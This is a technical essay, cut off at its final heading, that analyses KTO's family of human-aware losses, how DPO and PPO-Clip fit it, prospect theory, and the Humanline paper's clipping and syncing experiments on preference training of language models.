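Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare the loss functions of PPO and DPO, whereas the argument for a shared goal compares the policies they aim for. They define a family called human-aware losses and prove that it contains both DPO and PPO with the clipped surrogate, which they call PPO-Clip. A loss in this family subtracts a reference point from the log ratio of a response's probabilities under two models, then applies a function that converts the difference into subjective value. The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles.

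### Prospect theory's value function

In the simplest economic theory, a person judges a gamble by its average payoff. Kahneman and Tversky proposed in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that people attach value to gains and losses rather than to their final wealth. Gains and losses are measured from a starting point called the reference point. Someone who expected a bonus of \$1,000 and receives \$600 may experience this as a loss, although they are \$600 richer.

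Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, explain the shape of the value function by two principles. Diminishing sensitivity means that each further dollar matters less the further one already is from the reference point. Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In their formula, the value of a gain or loss depends on its size $d$, measured from the reference point:

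$$\text{value of a gain} = d^{\,\alpha}, \qquad \text{value of a loss} = -\lambda\, d^{\,\alpha}$$

The median person in their experiments had $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. With these numbers, a gain of \$100 has a value of 57.5 and a gain of \$200 has a value of 105.9, which is less than twice as much. A loss of \$100 has a value of −129.5. This person would be indifferent to a coin toss between losing \$100 and winning about \$251.

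*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble that wins \$100 with 80% probability and loses \$100 otherwise. Its average payoff is \$60, but most people would accept far less than \$60 to give it up. Under the median value function, it is worth about \$30. In prospect theory, people also misjudge probabilities, but Ethayarajh and colleagues leave this out because people never see a language model's full probability distribution.

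### The definition of a human-aware loss

In a gamble the outcome is an amount of money. For a language model, Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the money with a scaled log ratio,

$$r_\theta(x,y) = l(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $l(y)$ is a positive scaling factor. If $l(y) = \beta$, this is DPO's implicit reward. A human-aware loss is then any function that one can write in the form

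$$f(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C_D$$

The inner expectation is the reference point, the average scaled log ratio of responses drawn from some distribution $Q$. The loss therefore compares each response with others that the policy might have produced or that the data contain. The utility function $v_{x,y}$ must be non-decreasing but may differ between examples. The weight $a_{x,y}$ can be any nonzero number. Training minimises $f$, so a negative weight pushes a response's log ratio up relative to the reference point and a positive weight pushes it down. $C_D$ is a constant that depends only on the data $D$.

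A further restriction is that, with the data held fixed, the scaling factor, the weights, the utility functions and the constant may not depend on the policy or the reference model, although $Q$ may. So if the policy and the reference model are the same model, every log ratio is zero and the loss has the same value whichever model that is.

Ethayarajh and colleagues use this invariance to show that two other methods fall outside the family. One is sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which combines a margin between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses with an ordinary language modelling loss. The other is conditional supervised fine-tuning, which tags each training response as good or bad and then prompts the trained model for a good one. For both methods, the loss when the two models are identical depends on what that model is.

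The definition requires only one of the three ideas from prospect theory, the reference point. A utility function with no loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity, such as a straight line, still qualifies. Ethayarajh and colleagues give two reasons for not requiring the classic shape. A minority of people are averse to risk in losses as well as gains, and the log ratio is already the output of a curved function. They also say that the value function for money is almost certainly different from the one for text. The term "human-aware" is an analogy with "hardware-aware" algorithms, so the theorem describes the form of the loss functions and does not rely on measurements of labellers' utility functions.

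The current revision of the paper changes the proofs and some of the wording of the theory, but according to its acknowledgements the theoretical claims are the same as in the 2024 conference version. The weights in the definition seem to have changed, however. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) restates what appears to be the earlier definition, which has a single utility function and weights of only +1 and −1. (This restatement gives +1 to desirable responses, although a loss that training minimises needs the opposite sign.) The clipped surrogate would not fit that form directly, because advantages vary in size and the clip treats good and bad tokens differently. The current definition allows for both.

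### How DPO fits

The definition allows only one response per example, so Ethayarajh and colleagues fit DPO to it by moving the rejected response into the prompt. The pair $(x, y_l)$ becomes the prompt and $y_w$ the response. The policy ignores $y_l$, which is included only to specify the reference point.

The rest follows by substitution. Take $l(y) = \beta$, a weight of −1, the utility function $v(z) = \log\sigma(z)$, and a distribution $Q$ that always returns the rejected response. The reference point is then the rejected response's implicit reward, and the formula becomes

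$$-\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

which is exactly the DPO loss, with $C_D = 0$. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, suppose A's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.25. A's implicit reward is now $\log(0.25/0.2) \approx 0.223$ and B's is $\log(0.75/0.8) \approx -0.065$. Measured from B's, A's gain is 0.288, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.560.

The proof contains a small error in the claim that using the same model as policy and reference model "would always yield 0". The difference between the implicit rewards is 0 in that case, but the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. The argument still holds, because invariance requires a constant, which $\log 2$ is. One could also subtract $\log 2$ from the loss. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, shift their utility functions in this way so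 that they pass through zero, and note that this changes neither the gradient nor the optimal policy.

DPO's reference point is another response, so it moves during training. If training lowers the preferred response's log ratio by 1 and the rejected response's by 3, the preferred response becomes less likely, but it still gains 2 relative to the rejected response, and the loss falls to 0.127.

### How PPO-Clip fits

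PPO-Clip's loss contains no logarithm and no reference point, so it takes more work. The proof treats each token as a response and everything before it as the prompt. It considers the gradient steps on a single batch, with the sampled tokens and their advantages as fixed data. The old policy takes the place of the reference model, so the log ratio is $z = \log\rho_t$, where $\rho_t$ is PPO's probability ratio. The weight is minus the advantage, and the utility function depends on the advantage's sign:

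$$v(z) = \begin{cases} \min(e^{z},\,1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_t > 0 \\ \max(e^{z},\,1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

Exponentiating the log ratio gives the probability ratio. The utility function caps this ratio at $1+\epsilon$ for tokens with positive advantage and keeps it from falling below $1-\epsilon$ for tokens with negative advantage. Multiplying by minus the advantage gives the negative of the clipped surrogate, which is the loss a trainer minimises. The definition forbids a weight of zero, so tokens with an advantage of exactly zero need a separate utility function, which can be zero everywhere.

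This works only if the reference point is zero. Any other value would multiply the probability ratio by some factor and move the place where the clip acts. The proof therefore needs a distribution $Q$ under which the average log ratio is exactly zero. The old policy alone will not do, because its average is minus the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, which is negative as soon as the two differ. Under the new policy the average is the KL divergence in the other direction, which is positive. Some mixture of the two must give zero, and the share of the new policy in it is

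$$w = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

When A's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the two divergences are about 0.00700 and 0.00738 nats, so $w$ is about 0.487. The mixture gives A a probability of 0.2243. The average log ratio under the mixture is $0.2243 \times 0.2231 - 0.7757 \times 0.0645$, which is zero to the accuracy shown.

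The definition permits this construction because $Q$ may depend on both models. However, PPO never calculates the mixture, whose proportions change with every gradient step. The reference point in DPO is a response that a labeller compared with the preferred one, whereas in PPO-Clip it serves to make an unwanted term vanish. In practice, a token counts as a gain in PPO-Clip if it has become more likely than under the old policy.

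The formula gives the right numbers. On the first batch of the two-response example, without a KL penalty, the advantages are 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B. When the policy gives A a probability of 0.25, A's ratio of 1.25 exceeds the cap, so its utility is 1.2, while B's ratio and utility are both 0.9375. Averaged over the old policy's responses, the loss is −0.042, which is the negative of the clipped surrogate at that point.

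| Ingredient | DPO | PPO-Clip |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a response | The whole response | One token |
| Model in the denominator | Reference model | Old policy |
| Weight | −1 | Minus the advantage |
| Utility function | $\log\sigma(z)$ | $e^z$ with a cap or a floor |
| Reference point | The rejected response's implicit reward | Zero |

Liu and colleagues restate the result as covering DPO, PPO, GRPO and KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues designed from the definition. Liu and colleagues summarise the losses as differing only in the shape of the value function and the distribution that supplies the reference point. This understates the differences between DPO and PPO-Clip, which differ in every row of the table.

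### The two utility curves

The slope of the utility function determines how strongly an example affects the loss's gradient. The table gives the slopes at several distances from the reference point, with $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Log ratio relative to the reference point | DPO | PPO-Clip, good token | PPO-Clip, bad token |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
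| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 2.72 |

DPO gives a preferred response the most gradient weight when it has fallen far behind the rejected one, and the weight shrinks gradually as the response pulls ahead. PPO-Clip does nearly the reverse for a good token. Its gradient weight shrinks as the token's probability falls, grows slightly as the probability rises, and drops to zero at the cap. The two methods are more alike in how they treat bad outputs, because PPO-Clip also gives a bad token more weight the more its probability has risen.

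Both curves differ from the one Tversky and Kahneman found. DPO's curve shows loss aversion, since a loss of 1 lowers utility by 0.62 and a gain of 1 raises it by only 0.38. But the imbalance almost disappears close to the reference point. A loss of 0.1 lowers utility about 5% more than a gain of 0.1 raises it, whereas in the median value function for money the factor is 2.25 at every size. DPO's curve also becomes steeper as losses grow, which is the opposite of diminishing sensitivity. The curve for a good token in PPO-Clip flattens for large losses, as in prospect theory, but unlike prospect theory's curve it also bends upwards for small gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the utility functions implied by existing methods differ from those in the prospect theory literature.

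The shapes of the two losses do not matter when the policy equals the model it is compared with, because all log ratios are then zero and only the slope of each loss at that point counts. Suppose both losses receive the single comparison of A over B, with PPO's advantages set to +1 for A and −1 for B and the reference model used as the old policy. On the first gradient step, both losses move the policy in the same direction, and with $\beta = 1$ PPO's gradient is twice as large. For a real language model, the directions still match if PPO sums its token terms instead of averaging them over the response length, but the factor of two may not hold.

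The agreement ends quickly. Once A's probability reaches 0.25, A's ratio is over the cap and only B's term contributes to PPO's gradient. PPO's gradient has by then dropped from 6.25 to 1.25, while DPO's has dropped from 3.13 to 2.29. At 0.36, PPO's gradient is zero and DPO's is still 1.34. The two losses are therefore nearly equivalent for a very small step on the same data, but much less alike for larger updates.

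### A run of PPO is a series of losses

The proof for PPO-Clip covers training on one batch. Each new batch changes the advantages and the old policy, and therefore the loss. In the earlier six-round calculation without a KL penalty, PPO minimised six different human-aware losses, each comparing the policy with a different model. DPO would have minimised a single loss that always compared the policy with the reference model.

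Treating the advantages as fixed data also allows them to serve as weights. By definition, weights may not depend on either model, but an advantage depends on the old policy, which generated the batch and set the expectation against which PPO scores each token. This dependence is harmless within one batch because the advantages stay fixed. Most of PPO's behaviour comes from the dependence across batches, which the theorem doesn't describe.

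The description of PPO as a human-aware loss does not show the reference model or the KL penalty. In the standard set-up the penalty is part of the reward, so it affects the clipped surrogate only through the advantages. In the two-response example, when the old policy gives A a probability of 0.36, A's advantage is 0.64 without a penalty and 0.121 with a penalty at $\beta = 1$. The utility function, the reference point and the model in the denominator are the same in both cases, so the reference model's only effect is to make the weight about a fifth as large. When the old policy gives A a probability of 0.5, the penalty changes the advantage from 0.5 to −0.193, which reverses the direction of training. The penalty therefore determines whether A's probability stops at 0.405 or continues to 1.

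This also weakens one of the reasons for calling the log ratio a reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues rely on the result that the optimal policy's implicit rewards differ from the true rewards by an amount that depends only on the prompt. That result applies to DPO but not to PPO-Clip. When PPO converges, the new policy equals the old one, so the log ratio is zero for every response, good or bad. The log ratio, which can be interpreted as a learned reward in DPO, is therefore only the size of the latest step in PPO.

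### A separate KL term

Some trainers add the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward. In the form of GRPO that Liu and colleagues give, the loss includes the clipped part and $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and a fixed third model, such as the initial one. The loss then refers to two models besides the policy, but the definition of a utility-based loss allows only one.

The invariance test shows that the complete loss falls outside the family. When the policy equals the old policy, all ratios are 1 and the clipped part reduces to minus the average advantage, which is fixed. The KL term still varies, because it measures the distance to the third model. In the two-response example with the third model at 0.2 and $\beta = 1$, the term is 0 if the policy and the old policy are both at 0.2, and 0.069 if both are at 0.36. Ethayarajh and colleagues excluded SLiC for the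 same kind of variation. Their theorem therefore applies to the clipped part of GRPO, or to a GRPO loss without a KL term, but not to the complete loss.

Putting the penalty inside the reward avoids this result, because the penalty then counts as part of the weights. Both versions penalise the policy for moving away from a fixed model, yet membership can depend on where a programmer writes the penalty, which is a reason not to read too much into membership.

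The difficulty is milder if the penalty refers to the same model as the clip. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran an offline version of PPO in which the old policy was always the reference model, and they added a KL penalty to make training more stable. They estimated the penalty from the log ratios of the training tokens. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model, so the loss passes the invariance test. However, a human-aware loss requires a utility function that never decreases. For a good token, the combined utility decreases beyond the cap, because the clipped part is flat there while the penalty keeps growing. The loss can still meet the definition if each token is entered twice, once with the clipped utility and once with the penalty as a separate utility. The definition does not obviously forbid this, and the proof for DPO already rearranges its data.

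### KTO, a loss designed from the definition

Ethayarajh and colleagues also used the definition to design a new method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). It needs no pairs, only responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. The loss for one response is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

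Here $r_\theta$ is the plain log ratio, with $l(y) = 1$. The power function of prospect theory makes training numerically unstable, so a logistic function replaces it. The logistic function keeps the S-shape, concave for gains and convex for losses. The coefficients $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ represent loss aversion and are both 1 by default.

The reference point is the average log ratio of the policy's own responses, which is the KL divergence from the reference model. In the two-response example with A at 0.25, this divergence is 0.0074. A's log ratio of 0.223 is a gain of 0.216 over the reference point, and with $\beta = 1$ A's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.446. If training makes a desirable response more likely through a crude change that also affects many other responses, the divergence rises too and cancels much of the gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the policy therefore has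 to learn what specifically makes the response desirable.

In KTO, the KL divergence sets the reference point $z_0$, which determines where on the curve each example lies. Unlike the penalty in PPO, $z_0$ does not directly push the divergence down, because the trainer treats it as a fixed number when taking the gradient. KTO uses a rough estimate of $z_0$ because generating fresh text at every step would be slow. To get this estimate, it matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

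KTO's S-shaped curve is flat at both ends, so it gives almost no weight to examples whose log ratios are very far from the reference point. This helps if those examples are mislabelled but hurts if they are correct and hard to learn. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for noisier data.

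The KTO paper's main comparison with DPO used a seven-billion-parameter model, trained for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-generated preferences. KTO received the same preference data as DPO, with each pair split into a desirable and an undesirable response. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO scored 40.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, KTO scored 58.6% and DPO scored 58.2%.

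### What membership in the family implies

The family of human-aware losses is much broader than one would expect from its name. Without the clip, PPO's utility function is a plain exponential, which never decreases, so the unclipped surrogate also belongs to the family. In Schulman and colleagues' robotics experiments, training with that surrogate did worse than acting at random. Membership in the family therefore can't explain why the clipped surrogate is useful.

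Supervised fine-tuning also has an equivalent in the family, with a weight of −1, a linear utility function, and a zero reference point built from the same kind of mixture as for PPO-Clip. Its loss is minus the average log ratio of the training responses, which equals the ordinary fine-tuning loss minus the reference model's loss on the same data. The subtracted part does not depend on the policy, so both versions produce the same gradients and the same model. The same construction works for conditional supervised fine-tuning, one of the two methods that Ethayarajh and colleagues exclude. It fails for SLiC because the margin would have to depend on the reference model.

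That is a problem for the claim that membership in the family partly explains why methods such as DPO work better than supervised fine-tuning. The main evidence for the claim is a comparison in which DPO and the offline version of PPO matched or beat SLiC and conditional fine-tuning at every model size, with significant differences only at 13 billion parameters and above. Two methods from each class are a small sample, as Ethayarajh and colleagues partly concede when they call both classes diverse. One of the two methods outside the family also trains in the same way as a loss inside it, so the comparison is better evidence about these four methods than about whether membership matters.

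Human-aware losses can differ greatly in performance. In the UltraFeedback experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed only KTO's utility function, and all three versions were human-aware losses. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, KTO scored 52.6% with the S-shaped curve, 43.2% with a curve that is concave everywhere, like DPO's, and 6.1% with a straight line. Li and colleagues, who trained an image generator on images marked as liked or disliked, also tried concave, convex and S-shaped curves and found that the S-shaped one worked best. Both results support a more modest version of the view, in which the shape of the utility function matters and the family is a convenient way to describe the choices. Ethayarajh and colleagues come close to this position when they conclude that no human-aware loss is best in every setting.

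Human-aware losses can have different optimal policies. Suppose 73.1% of labellers prefer A in the two-response example and the rest prefer B. DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 0.405, as does the optimum of the KL-regularised goal. KTO, with each preferred response marked desirable and each rejected one undesirable, pushes A's probability towards 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove the general result and count it in KTO's favour, because the response that the majority rejected can remain the more likely one under DPO's optimum. But KTO's optimum also departs from the goal that PPO and DPO are supposed to share. The theorem about human-aware losses therefore cannot establish that PPO and DPO are equivalent, because it would hold even if their optimal policies differed.

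## Clipping as a model of how people perceive probability

Prospect theory also describes how people misjudge probabilities, but the definition of human-aware losses leaves this out. In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues argue that PPO's clip reproduces this misjudgement, and that this helps explain why methods that train on fresh samples, such as PPO and GRPO, usually outperform DPO on fixed data. If so, adding the clip to DPO could provide the same benefit.

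### How people weight probabilities

In prospect theory, people judge a gamble using decision weights instead of probabilities. An outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. For a gain, one takes the probability of doing at least that well, distorts it, and subtracts the distorted probability of doing better. The distortion is the capacity function:

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

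When $\gamma = 1$, the probabilities stay as they are, but for most people $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome and moves towards the smallest loss.

Liu and colleagues consider a gamble with a 60% chance of winning \$50, a 20% chance of winning \$100 and a 20% chance of losing \$100. The chance of winning at least \$50 is 0.8 and the chance of winning \$100 is 0.2. If someone perceives these as 0.8 and 0.3, the \$100 prize has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the \$50 prize 0.5 instead of 0.6. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains, $\gamma = 0.61$, the weights would be 0.26 for the \$100 prize and 0.35 for the \$50 prize.

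Decision weights can have a large effect on choices. The simpler gamble from the previous section, an 80% chance of winning \$100 and a 20% chance of losing it, is worth about \$30 under the median value function alone, but about \$2 when the median decision weights are included.

### The bound on utility error

Liu and colleagues keep the log ratio as the outcome and assume that people distort its probability in the same way as they do for money. Let $\omega$ be the perceived distribution, $Q$ the distribution that supplies the training data, and $v$ the value function. The average value under one distribution then differs from the average value under the other by at most

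$$|u(\omega) - u(Q)| \;\le\; \|v\|_\infty\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value that $v$ can take. The closer the training data are to what people perceive, the more accurately the average over the data measures perceived utility.

In the two-response example, suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.2 and both responses count as gains, and A is the better one. The median curve turns 0.2 into 0.26. If no value exceeds 1 in magnitude, data sampled from the policy give an error of at most 0.15. For a fixed dataset with equal numbers of A and B, the limit is 0.49. But a fixed dataset with 26% A responses would match perception exactly, so it would have no error. Liu and colleagues therefore regard the source of the data as incidental.

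The bound alone can't show which of two data sources is better, because a large divergence permits a large error but does not guarantee one. Liu and colleagues say they prove that samples from the current policy approximate perception better than offline data do, but their comparison rests on an illustration in which responses from a weaker model have log ratios that are too low on average, and responses from a stronger model have log ratios that are too high. This tendency is plausible, but some offline datasets will be exceptions. The proof also treats the decision weights as probabilities that sum to 1, which they need not do when a gamble has both gains and losses. In the three-outcome gamble, the median weights add up to 0.86.

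### From random thresholds to the clipping range

Nobody can measure the perceived distribution over a model's responses, so Liu and colleagues simulate it by rejection sampling, which turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. To sample from the policy, the method starts with tokens from a comparison model, which is the model in the denominator of the probability ratio $\rho$ (the old policy in PPO, the reference model in DPO). For each token, it draws $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and discards the token if $\rho < MU$, where $M$ is a number that $\rho$ never exceeds. For example, a token whose ratio is half of $M$ is kept half the time.

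Perception enters when decision weights replace the probabilities. Liu and colleagues argue that a response with probability $p$ has a weight of about $p^\gamma$. This is a product over tokens, so the test can work one token at a time. It now compares $\rho^\gamma$ with $MU$, where $M$ is the upper limit of $\rho^\gamma$. Raising both sides to the power $1/\gamma$ gives the rule

$$\text{discard the token if}\quad \rho < M' B, \qquad B = U^{1/\gamma} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\gamma, 1), \qquad M' = M^{1/\gamma}$$

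The Beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1, and its two parameters determine its mean and spread. When $\gamma = 1$, the distribution is uniform and the rule reduces to ordinary rejection sampling.

Liu and colleagues' method, humanline sampling, keeps rejected tokens in the response but stops their gradients, because discarding the tokens would leave incoherent text. It also adds a corresponding test on $1/\rho$, with its own Beta variable, and lets both parameters of each Beta distribution vary.

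Fixed thresholds arise as a limit. To get a lower limit of $\epsilon_P$, let $M_P$ be the upper limit of $\rho$ and choose

$$B_P \sim \mathrm{Beta}\Big(k\,\tfrac{\epsilon_P}{M_P},\; k\big(1 - \tfrac{\epsilon_P}{M_P}\big)\Big)$$

The threshold $M_P B_P$ has a mean of $\epsilon_P$ for every $k$, and its variance shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. The table shows this for $M_P = 4$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.8$.

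| $k$ | Beta parameters | Mean threshold | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 20 and 80 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 and 8,000 | 0.8 | 0.016 |

The same construction turns the mirror-image test into a fixed upper bound $\epsilon_R$. In the limit, a token contributes to the gradient only if its ratio lies between $\epsilon_P$ and $\epsilon_R$. Setting $\epsilon_P$ to 0.8 and $\epsilon_R$ to 1.2 gives PPO's usual clipping range.

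However, the limit is far from human perception. The perceptual rule requires a first parameter of at most 1 and a second of exactly 1, while the last row of the table has 2,000 and 8,000. With $\gamma = 0.61$ and the same upper limit of 4, the threshold would average 1.52 with a standard deviation of 1.20. The psychology doesn't imply a fixed threshold of 0.8, and the construction could produce almost any other range just as easily. The theorem shows that clipping and perceptual sampling belong to one adjustable family, but not that PPO's clip matches how people perceive probabilities.

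### The assumptions behind the weights

The rejection step also has a gap. Comparing $\rho^\gamma$ with a uniform threshold would give the right distribution if the tokens came from a distorted version of the comparison model, but the proof assumes that they come from the comparison model itself. The surviving tokens then follow a blend of the policy and the comparison model, proportional to $\pi_\theta^{\gamma}$ times the comparison model's probability to the power $1-\gamma$. Suppose the comparison model gives A a probability of 0.2, the policy gives it 0.36, and $\gamma$ is 0.61. Weights of $p^\gamma$, rescaled to sum to 1, would give A a share of 0.41. The procedure gives it 0.29, which moves A back towards the comparison model instead of exaggerating the rarer response. If the two models are identical, the procedure causes no distortion.

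The weight $p^\gamma$ also depends on the assumption that responses more extreme than the one being weighted have negligible total probability. Liu and colleagues defend this by noting that the vast majority of possible sequences are nonsensical or irrelevant. But a trained model gives nonsense very little total probability, however many such sequences there are. For a typical sampled response that counts as a gain, better responses have about half of the gains' total probability. Its weight is then roughly proportional to $p$. If better responses have a total probability of 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.61, a response with probability $10^{-50}$ has a weight of about $5\times10^{-51}$, whereas $p^\gamma$ is about $3\times10^{-31}$.

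Liu and colleagues also use response length to simplify the weights. That step is sound, because the denominator of the capacity function approaches 1 as $p$ approaches zero. But length does not put a response at the extreme end of the ranking.

Even if the derivation is correct, people might not perceive text as they perceive money. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh argues that the distortion is systematic and has a consistent shape across people, so one can think about information gained instead of money. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this analogy holds.

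Research on how people learn about risks gives a reason for doubt. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews experiments in which people either read a gamble's probabilities or learn them by repeatedly sampling its outcomes. Offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32, most people who read the odds choose the sure loss, as if they overweighted the rare event, whereas most who learn by sampling take the risk, as if they underweighted it. For events with probabilities of 5% or less, choices differed between the two conditions by an average of 13.3 percentage points. People get to know a language model by reading its responses, which is closer to sampling, so they might underweight rare events rather than overweight them.

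*Experience and rationality under risk* cautions that the gap is in what people choose, and that relying on small samples or recent draws could produce it without any change in the weighting function. The gap therefore doesn't show which weighting function applies to text, but it weakens the case for using one taken from gambles with stated odds.

Economists also dispute whether probability weighting explains the results for money. Ryan Oprea found that people valued lotteries and riskless versions of them almost identically, and attributed the usual patterns to the difficulty of the task. Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published research, reports that 75% of Oprea's participants made errors on comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued the riskless versions at their average payoff and the lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. The evidence on money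 therefore looks fairly secure, and the weaker part of the argument is the assumption that it applies to text.

### What the theorem leaves out of PPO

The theorem covers only the clipped component of PPO's loss. Humanline sampling stops the gradient of every token outside the range, but PPO's minimum keeps the gradient of tokens that have left the range in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which matters because PPO performed badly without the minimum in Wang and colleagues' test.

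The rule in *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, matches the theorem more closely. When GLM-5 trains on long coding and search tasks, the software that generates text may receive new weights partway through a response, so tracking the exact old policy would take a lot of resources. The trainer therefore compares the policy with the probabilities recorded during generation and masks every token whose ratio falls outside a set range. According to Chicago Booth, Ethayarajh describes GLM-5's training as a scalable combination of online and humanline alignment. The report justifies the mask as protection against instability when the policy has moved too far. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) similarly explains such rules as a way to keep samples with extreme ratios from dominating an update. Using the rule in a large model provides evidence that it is practical, but not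 that it works because it reflects how people perceive probability.

Some training runs succeed with almost no clipping. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) tracked the probability ratios in a GRPO variant and found them concentrated between 0.95 and 1.05 throughout training, so the clip almost never took effect. Clipping can't explain much of the result in such runs, whether it is meant to stabilise training or to model how people perceive probability.

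### The humanline variants of DPO, KTO and GRPO

Liu and colleagues turn the theory into two changes that apply to any loss with a comparison model. The first is humanline syncing. Every $k$ steps, after computing the loss but before updating the policy, the trainer copies the policy's weights into the comparison model. With $k = 1$, the comparison model is always the policy as it was before the latest update. They reason that people judge a model against what they have come to expect from it, so the comparison model should change as the policy improves.

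The second change, humanline clipping, restricts each token's log ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 before it enters the loss, equivalent to ratios between 0.22 and 4.48. DPO then sums the restricted log ratios of each response and computes its loss as usual. GRPO clips twice, because its own clip remains inside the loss. A token outside the wider humanline range has no gradient in either term of GRPO's minimum, so the minimum can no longer push the token's ratio back into that range.

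Syncing removes the fixed reference model that ties ordinary DPO to the KL-regularised goal, so humanline DPO can end up with different probabilities. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, ordinary DPO stops at a probability of 0.405 for A when 73.1% of labels favour A. With syncing at every step, the log ratios reflect only the latest update and, if the updates are small, never grow large enough to match the labels. Training therefore keeps raising the probability of A towards 1.

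### The experiments on instruction-following

Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with all three losses. The offline runs used 10,000 preference pairs from a version of UltraFeedback scored by the reward model ArmoRM. For the online runs, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt, ArmoRM scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. The policy generated new data about every 32 steps, and the total amount of training data was similar across runs. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers, followed by the raw win rate.

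| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% / 16.1% | 24.8% / 20.2% | 25.0% / 23.0% |
| KTO | 17.4% / 14.1% | 22.2% / 14.7% | 22.5% / 19.5% |
| GRPO | 15.5% / 12.6% | 25.2% / 18.1% | 25.1% / 18.8% |

On the length-controlled measure, online training was 1.3 to 1.6 times as good as offline training, and the humanline changes closed the gap for every loss. On raw win rates, they closed most of the gap for GRPO and somewhat more than half of it for DPO, but almost none for KTO, whose humanline version produced the shortest answers. The online GRPO run was also a fairly easy benchmark to match, because it used groups of only two responses and so made little use of GRPO's ability to learn from graded scores. Adding the humanline changes to online training helped only slightly, as the theory predicts.

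The humanline run finished more than six times faster than the online one, even though syncing roughly doubled the time that offline GRPO took.

The quality of the offline data still mattered. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma2-27B-Instruct with humanline DPO on two datasets with the same prompts but responses from different models. With responses from Gemma2-9B-Instruct, the trained model reached a length-controlled win rate of 67.5%, compared with 66.5% for online DPO. With responses from Llama3-8B-Instruct, it reached only 56.3%. Even with the better dataset, its raw win rate was lower than that of online DPO, at 61.4% compared with 74.2%. Liu and colleagues therefore call the match with online training an empirical regularity and not a guarantee.

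### Sampling less often in mathematics

For mathematical reasoning, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and formatting. The standard run generated new responses at every step. Another run generated 64 times as many responses every 64 steps, so the total amount of data was the same but much of it came from an outdated policy. Ordinary GRPO performed significantly worse on this schedule. Humanline GRPO on the same schedule matched the standard run within 1,000 steps, and after 1,600 steps both solved 59.3% of MATH500, a test set of 500 competition problems.

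Syncing at every step worked best for instruction-following, but here it made the reward collapse. Syncing every 12 to 24 steps was slower but stable. Training stability explains this sensitivity more easily than perception does, particularly as no person judges the answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that perceptual biases may still help because the reasoning is in human language, but they do not test this.

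### What the ablation says about clipping

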